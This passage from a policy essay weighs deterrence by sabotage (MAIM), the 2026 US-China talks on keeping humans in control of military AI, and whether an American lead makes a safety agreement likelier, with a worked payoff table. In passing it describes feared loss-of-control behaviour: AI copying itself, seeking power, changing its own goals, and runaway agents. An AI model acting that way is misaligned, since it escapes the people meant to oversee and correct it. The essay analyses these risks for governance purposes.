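They also think deterrence could become more dangerous as security improves. If AI helps a laboratory fix its software flaws and catch intruders, covert sabotage may stop working and leave missiles as the only threat. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a superintelligence there. Even now, cyberattacks may be less effective than MAIM requires. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research showing that few cyberattacks have done severe, targeted damage, even during wars. The best-known success is Stuxnet, a program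 that the United States and Israel are widely believed to have used against Iran. It destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, which Iran soon replaced.

Even successful deterrence would probably be temporary. Sabotage can stop a huge data centre, but it can't stop researchers from finding better algorithms, which may eventually let a dangerous project run without one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also report the worry that governments in a long standoff would train their AI to defeat an enemy, which could encourage the power-seeking that makes AI hard to control. They don't reject deterrence, because it might buy time for safety research, and they think it deserves most consideration if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage seems close.

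Deterrence could also provide the enforcement that an agreement lacks, since each side would know that serious cheating might lead to sabotage. But combining the two is awkward because inspectors need to know where the data centres are and how they operate, which is the same information an attacker would need.

Wang's newspaper advertisement about winning "the AI war" appeared two months before the MAIM proposal. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, by November 2026 he was Meta's chief AI officer and was warning in an essay that people would struggle to keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

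### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

So far the American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk and have made a few general statements. In late 2025 Xi Jinping promoted a World AI Cooperation Organisation that could set rules and make AI a "public good", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The United States rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies. Officials from the two countries held a dialogue on AI shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls it their first, although Biden administration officials had met Chinese counterparts in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024.

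At the September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. But it doesn't restrict what either country builds, and on the day the two governments announced it, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

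Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump had told the other leaders there that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). The next day he said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". He later told Fox News that both wanted moderate safety regulations, but that he wouldn't accept any that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*).

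The only specifics came from Bessent, who said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this, and TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement Bessent described resembles the one Xi made with President Biden in November 2024, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such rules are almost impossible to verify, because a weapon that waits for an officer to press a button looks the same from outside as one that doesn't.

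China's account is vaguer. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes China's official record of the meeting as short and adding little detail. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control (cited in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). This is compatible with what Bessent described, but it doesn't confirm a rule about military decisions.

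A few days before the meeting, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China analyst Matt Sheehan, whom jacquesthibs cites, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The warning goes further than most Chinese leaders' speeches, but according to NDTV, a framework that China's internet regulator published in September 2025 had already described AI suddenly becoming much more intelligent, copying itself and seeking power.

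The *Qiushi* article doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change in policy. Chinese companies are pursuing the technology the article warns about. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

In early December Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a conference in Hong Kong that China should not restrict AI development because of one fear or another. The Russian news site sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ* attributes the report to the South China Morning Post. But Gao would accept restrictions on systems that might exceed their designed limits or change their own goals, which leaves more room for countries to agree on safety rules than on how fast to develop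 AI.

The Straits Times reported that the presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. An understanding on loss of control would mean more if it specified which systems it covered and which tests they had to pass.

### Whether a lead makes an agreement easier

Anthropic argues that a large American lead would improve the chances of an agreement. China would have less to lose by accepting limits if it had little hope of winning, and the United States could offer more and worry less about cheating. Amodei, quoted by Qian, therefore wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" while they slow down.

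Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research centre GovAI, replies that nobody can say how large a lead would be enough. When she visited Washington, several people told her that tighter export controls would make the United States comfortable with slowing down, but none had a clear answer when she asked how far ahead it needed to be. She thinks the reason is psychological, in that Americans see China trailing in tests of models and then worry about some other Chinese advantage, such as talent or electricity.

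She finds most of these worries exaggerated. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to use the extra power for computing. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. If the fear doesn't depend on the size of the lead, increasing the lead won't remove it, and getting further ahead will always seem to take priority over slowing down.

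A bigger American lead may also make China less willing to agree to limits. The state newspaper China Daily called the American companies' calls for restraint a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, according to CNA. An expert cited in Kommersant's *Трамп отверг замедление развития ИИ из-за угрозы уничтожения человечества* expects any agreement to be soft and hard to enforce. The expert's reasoning is that Americans may see limits as a threat to their leadership, while the Chinese may see them as a way to make that leadership permanent.

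Some Chinese engineers feel the same distrust. In a blog post translated in Zhang (2026), *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu writes that he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He says other companies would develop their models even if he held back, and he particularly doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

The worked example can show how both sides might be partly right. Suppose China values a win at 0.9 if it keeps its AI under control, and an American win under the same condition at 0.1, because it fears domination. The chance of losing control is 30% if both countries race and 10% if they agree on safety. In the last column, the agreement also protects China enough to raise the value it puts on an American win to 0.5.

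| American chance of being first | China's value if both race | With an agreement on safety alone | With an agreement that also protects China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.294 | 0.378 | 0.594 |
| 90% | 0.126 | 0.162 | 0.486 |

A larger American lead makes refusal much worse for China, as Anthropic expects. It also reduces what China gains from an agreement on safety alone, from 0.084 to 0.036, because a country that fears its rival's victory cares less about whether that victory is safe. China would most want protection against domination by the leading country. Such a promise would be hard to believe from Americans who talk about lasting superiority or, like Amodei, about weakening autocracies from within.

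The history of arms control also supports both sides. In 1922 Japan accepted a smaller battle fleet than America's or Britain's, partly because the United States could have outbuilt it. In 1983 the Soviet Union walked out of talks on medium-range missiles when NATO began deploying new ones in Europe, but four years later it signed a treaty that eliminated the whole class. The pressure may have worked, though AI developers may not have four years to reach an agreement. On the other hand, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan while the United States had a nuclear monopoly, and the first agreement to limit long-range missiles came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up.

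Anthropic's view would gain support if China offered more concessions as its disadvantage grew, for instance by accepting inspections after the United States tightened chip controls. The critics' view would gain support if tighter controls led China to break off talks or hide its projects, or if American officials kept raising the lead they said they needed. Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Chinese leaders continued talks during a dispute over new chip restrictions, so American pressure hasn't ended diplomacy, but they have not agreed to any major concessions.

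The evidence about the United States favours the critics more clearly. In September Trump cited America's lead as a reason to keep going. He claimed that the country was ahead "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and said that some people put the lead at two years. That is more than most measurements show and matches the lead that Anthropic wants.
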